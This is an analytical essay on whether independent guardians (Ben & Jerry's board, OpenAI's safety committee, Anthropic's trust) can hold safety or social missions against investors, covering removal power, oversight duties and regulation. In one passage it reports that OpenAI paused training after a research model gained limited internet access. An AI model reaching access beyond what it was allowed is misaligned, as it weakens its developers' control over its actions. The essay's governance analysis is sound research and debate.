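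Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. The founding documents called the mission progressive but nonpartisan and tied it to causes such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone for dairy cows.

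For two decades the directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. According to a complaint the directors later filed in court, the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever kept it open after they objected that closing it would devastate the local economy. The complaint is partisan, but if it is accurate, the directors protected people who had no vote in the company.

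The public break came over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream there under license since the late 1980s, including in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967. Activists had pressed the directors since about 2014 to end sales in that territory, and in July 2020, under a new chair, Anuradha Mittal, the board resolved to do so. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they are, so ending sales in the territory would in practice mean ending them in Israel too.

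On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the directors told NBC that this was not their position. At least six American states sold their Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel. Zinger sued. In June 2022, about six months before his license was due to expire, Unilever settled by handing him the whole business in Israel and the territories, along with the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the trademark. He could then sell there indefinitely.

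The directors sued Unilever, which settled that December. It promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups of Mittal's choosing, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Under a later amendment, it also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to Palestinian almond growers. When the two sides disagreed over which groups should get the money, an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably refused Mittal's first choices. The directors sued again in November 2024.

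Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in late 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which quickly took control of Ben & Jerry's board, something Unilever had not done. Magnum changed the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Magnum alleged serious misconduct by Mittal, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board* (2026), while Cohen accused the company of "destroying" the social mission. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

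### Whether the guardians defeated their own mission

Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble", meaning that the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission as they understood it. The harm to investors is hard to measure. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company published disappointing results in the same week. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a fall of $20 to $26 billion over the following months, when commodity prices were also rising. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in 2022, but by then he had also failed to buy a large business from the drug company GSK, and an activist investor had joined his board. The divestments by American states are the harm most clearly due to the directors, because the states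 acted under anti-boycott laws.

The claim that the directors defeated their own purpose is stronger, since Zinger ended up better off. But the directors did win money for Palestinian growers, which served the same cause, and Unilever chose to hand over the Israeli business. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that the danger comes from the parent company, which can mistreat a subsidiary with a social purpose because nothing checks it. On that reading, the directors had too little power. They could veto a license but couldn't stop the owner from giving the business away. They argued in court that the transfer broke the acquisition agreement, but settled before trial.

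Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers. That role may have influenced how he assigns blame, though most of his facts come from court filings and press reports that anyone can check.

His second case is OpenAI, where the directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but reinstated him within five days under pressure from the staff and Microsoft. Most of those directors left, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded leaders, later founded rival companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". This case is weaker because the directors' main complaint was that Altman had been dishonest, and Fried and Reiter allow that safety may not have been the real motive. Sutskever and Murati might also have left anyway, and nobody has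 measured how careful OpenAI was before and after.

Anthropic is the third case, and its trustees have had no public crisis. Two of the three arrangements have therefore broken down, but over a long combined period. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its breakdown, OpenAI has had guardians and investors together since 2019, and Anthropic created its trust in 2023. Together they give about 32 years of experience, or one breakdown every 16 years. Because there are so few events, the 95% interval for the yearly rate, assuming it is constant, runs from under 1%, which most companies could tolerate, to over 20%, which would be alarming.

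The evidence also lacks a comparison group. Fried and Reiter doubt that either breakdown would have happened under ordinary directors, but ordinary directors have also presided over disasters, as Boeing's did. Fried and Reiter's sample is small partly because they leave out companies whose guardians rarely fight with investors. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation appoints most of the board of the drug company Novo Nordisk. The trust needs profits to pay for a school and the foundation needs them to pay for medical research, so both want roughly what investors want. Excluding such companies is reasonable, but it leaves only those where open conflict was most likely.

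Counting breakdowns also misses guardians who fail quietly. A trustee who approves every dangerous product causes no lawsuits and loses shareholders no money, at least until the disaster. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may fail in this way too. Their two cases still give a practical warning, because in both the guardians took a dramatic step that someone else was able to reverse, and they seem to have misjudged their own power.

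### What the guardians of OpenAI and Anthropic have done

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has wider powers on paper than a veto over releases. Fried and Reiter quote the terms agreed with Delaware and California, which let the committee halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The terms also define "safety and security issues" to include everything the committee does and decides, so a director cannot easily treat a decision the committee has taken up as ordinary budgeting, where profit counts.

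There is no well-documented case of the committee stopping or delaying a model. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, which OpenAI then released. The veto may have gone unused because executives hold back anything they expect the committee to reject, or because the committee approves whatever it is shown. Outsiders cannot tell which unless the committee publishes its reasons.

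In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). It is unclear whether the committee or the executives ordered either pause. If the executives did, the pauses are evidence that management will sometimes accept a delay, but they do not test the guardians, who matter most when management refuses one.

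Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government's center for AI standards, joined the committee and both of OpenAI's boards in September 2026. He had also been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He can judge a risk estimate for himself, which most trustees and directors can't. But because he sits on the corporation's board, he may have to review decisions he helped make. The Delaware terms require two Foundation directors to stay off that board, and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, counts as one of them, but Christiano doesn't.

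Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's guardians to take little dramatic action in the near term. The new directors presumably got their seats because they would behave differently from the old ones. Rivals have caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would protect the public less. Engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Because the Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, its directors have more money for causes they favor when the company prospers. These are all reasons for a guardian to approve a release, though only some are good reasons.

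Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed Anthropic's trust in 2026 and answered "Kinda" when considering whether it elected a majority of the board. Anthropic announced on 14 April that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. Fried and Reiter list the four trust-appointed directors as Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps, Vas Narasimhan and Daniela Amodei, the company's president. By October, according to loops, Amodei held one of the common stockholders' seats instead, Chris Liddell had become a trust director, and nobody had replaced Kreps, who left in May. If both lists are right, the trust had probably not yet had four directors from outside the company's management serving at once.

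The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when Anthropic relaxed a safety commitment. It had previously paused development of models that it could class as dangerous. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Fried and Reiter, the company said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Under Anthropic's policy, the trustees had a right to be consulted about changes. Their advice is not public, and their appointees did not yet have a majority, so the change is weak evidence of how they would use one. It does show that a company can relax a safety limit in response to competition while trustees are in office.

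There is also no well-documented case of the trustees delaying or altering a release. Fried told Gioino in June that the arrangement had not yet been tested. The trustees have also changed often. Of the first five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah was still serving in late October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined, but by late October he was no longer among the four serving. When he was appointed, there were only three trustees for five seats. This turnover prevents the entrenchment that Unilever came to regret, but it leaves trustees little time to learn a technical subject before they might have to oppose the people explaining it to them.

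### Who can remove a guardian

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is less likely to break down, mainly because a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. They call this investor removal power a "kill switch". The trust's own lawyers, Morley and colleagues, call it a failsafe, and say the required majority grows as the technology becomes more powerful.

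The lawyers did not say how large the majority has to be, and Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that the figure was not public. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, had already complained that nobody could assess the failsafe without that figure. If Amazon and Google held enough of the votes, a few investors with a financial motive might easily reach the threshold. AI Lab Watch objected to the secrecy and did not argue that the trust should be all-powerful.

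Anthropic's public offering has eased that worry. According to Anthropic, its "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting stock, and the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. If the failsafe depends on a share of that vote, outside investors cannot reach a simple majority without the founders. The founders would need only a third of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds threshold. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He identifies which voters could do this, but the percentage required still matters because it determines how many employees the founders would have to win over.

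Whoever holds the power, it changes what a trustee can do. Suppose the trustees want to delay a model that carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion. The delay would remove the danger, and it is worth up to $20 billion to society. The company is worth $1.5 trillion, so its investors' expected loss from the disaster is only $1.5 billion. Suppose also that dismissing the trustees would cost investors $3 billion in lost customers and political trouble. The investors come out ahead by dismissing them whenever

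*C* > *p* × *A* + *R*

where *C* is the cost of the delay to investors, *p* the probability of disaster, *A* the value of the company and *R* the cost of removing the trustees. Here the right-hand side is $4.5 billion. If the delay costs $2 billion, the investors put up with it. If it costs $10 billion, they dismiss the trustees, although the delay is still worth twice its cost to society.

With removal power, therefore, a safety limit that was supposed to hold regardless of cost gives way when a model is valuable enough. More capable models will probably be both more dangerous and more profitable, so the limit is most likely to fail for the most dangerous ones.

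Fried and Reiter reply that investors would not use the switch when humanity was really at risk, because they would fear public criticism or government intervention, which would make *R* very large in the formula. This is plausible if the danger is obvious. But a one-in-a-thousand risk is rarely obvious, and executives could sincerely tell investors that the trustees had misread the evidence. Trustees who expect to lose that argument may never object. Fried sees this as a merit, since guardians "can't go too far".

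Trustees whom nobody can remove are open to the same criticism as boards with many constituencies. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", and Berle made much the same objection to corporate managers in 1932. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably for two decades, until people Unilever had not chosen took control of the board to pursue a cause Unilever had not foreseen. The power to remove trustees would also matter for safety, because trustees could become convinced that only their own company can be trusted with a dangerous technology and urge it to hurry. If nobody could dismiss them, the insulation meant to protect the public would make that mistake harder to correct.

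Separating the power to dismiss a guardian from the power to end the priority could ease the dilemma. A large majority of stockholders could dismiss a trustee, but a court or a scientific academy would choose the successor, who would have the same duty. A release that the old trustees had blocked could stay blocked until the new ones reviewed it. Investors could then remove a reckless or foolish trustee but would have less to gain from dismissing a careful one.

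OpenAI already has a partial version. The holders of two thirds of the shares that the Foundation does not own can remove up to a third of the corporation's directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation fills the vacancies. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak, which is true if its purpose is to protect investors' returns. It also does not apply to the Foundation's own directors. Magnum says it will appoint a new independent chair for Ben & Jerry's, who will then appoint the other independent directors. The independent seats would remain, but Magnum's choice of chair could shape all the later appointments.

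### Who can take a guardian to court

Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation's directors over how they balance its interests. In a listed company, the minimum is $2 million of stock. That is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offering price, so a wealthy employee or a small fund could qualify. OpenAI was not listed when it restructured in October 2025, so a suit would have required 2% of its stock, then worth about $10 billion.

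Such a suit would be hard to win. The statute doesn't say how much weight directors must give each interest, and it holds them to a lenient standard. Fried and Reiter note that no Delaware court has added guidance. Directors who fail to meet the standard normally owe no damages unless they had a personal conflict of interest. Few stockholders have a reason to sue a company for being too careless, because they would be asking the court to reduce its profits.

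State attorneys general have a stronger position at OpenAI. They can intervene if the Foundation appoints, or fails to remove, directors who act against the mission, or if the safety committee neglects its job. They do not need to own shares, and voters elect them in both California and Delaware. But Fried and Reiter suspect that the attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political influence to act effectively, and most of the people an AI disaster could harm do not vote in either state. The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because of their powers over charities, which do not extend to Anthropic because it was never a charity and its trust is noncharitable.

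Delaware's courts also enforce a duty of oversight, named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they ignore its warnings. For years these claims almost always failed, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the state's supreme court let stockholders proceed with one over a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, although this was the most important legal risk for a company that made only ice cream. The 2021 Boeing ruling applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety, and a 2023 McDonald's ruling extended the duty to senior officers.

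Meson (2026), in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, argues that a board's decision to build or deploy AI triggers this duty. Directors face more personal risk here than in a suit over balancing, because a failure of oversight counts as disloyalty, and a company's charter cannot excuse them from paying damages for that. An AI company whose board never discussed the dangers of its models would be in a position much like Blue Bell's.

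This duty still falls well short of a safety limit. It requires directors to have a system and respond to it. A board that receives a safety report, debates it and approves a risky release has probably complied. A safety committee makes directors harder to sue, since it is good evidence that they had a system. Any damages go to the company, because the stockholders sue on its behalf. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, not to the families of those who died in the crashes.

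The successful claims have also mostly concerned companies that operated under detailed safety laws. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to break into its customers' systems, partly because the stockholders could not point to a law the company had broken. Courts regard most other dangers as business risks, which directors may accept. If few laws govern the catastrophic risks from a new model, the oversight duty is harder to enforce.

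### Whether only governments can do the job

Roberto Tallarita, who criticized stakeholder governance with Bebchuk, concluded from the OpenAI crisis in late 2023 that corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, summarized his reasons. A company that is serious about a social purpose has to restrain both investors and executives, and nobody has yet designed a structure that keeps the profit motive out for good. Independence alone gives directors no reason to pursue the social goal. If AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a careful board to shut it down.

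He still saw some use for better boards in the meantime. He suggested outside scrutiny of their decisions, ways to make safety profitable, and directors with enough "cognitive distance" from AI developers to see the risks differently. That last suggestion conflicts somewhat with appointments like Christiano's, because the people best able to check a risk estimate tend to have trained and worked with the people who produced it.

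Competition strengthens his case. If trustees at one company block a dangerous product, a rival without trustees can release it. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians at one or two companies are unlikely to do society much good, and they do not expect other companies to adopt them voluntarily. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies guardians, though both had seen OpenAI's up close. The February change to Anthropic's policy is an example of the same problem at a company that has trustees. A law covering every developer would remove the excuse that someone less careful will go first, at least where it applied.

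Leo Strine, who supports worker seats on boards, also argues that government regulation of corporate AI remains important. Strine (2025) reviews earlier technologies that companies developed for profit and warns against letting corporations undermine regulation. That warning also applies to Tallarita's proposal, because the companies with the most to lose from strict rules also have the most money to spend on weakening them.

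The argument for relying on boards is that they know more than governments and can act sooner. A safety committee can see a model's test results before the public knows the model exists, and can halt a release the same day. Legislators may take years to pass a rule, and by then the models it describes are obsolete. Fried and Reiter themselves accept that governments can regulate such a fast-changing technology only to a limited extent, and they see why society might benefit from guardians inside the companies. Governments have conflicts of interest too, as Lower Saxony's seats on Volkswagen's board showed.

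These advantages are real, but they only help a board that is willing to act. The directors of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI were willing to act but lost. There is no public sign yet that the present guardians have tried. Speed is also of little use to a trustee who can only dismiss directors after a release.

The two approaches also depend on each other more than the argument between them suggests. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is trivial beside the cost of delaying a major model. But once a law sets a safety requirement, directors who made no effort to find out whether their company was complying could face an oversight claim of the kind that succeeded against Blue Bell and Boeing. A trustee who wanted to stop a release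 could also tell investors that the law left no choice.
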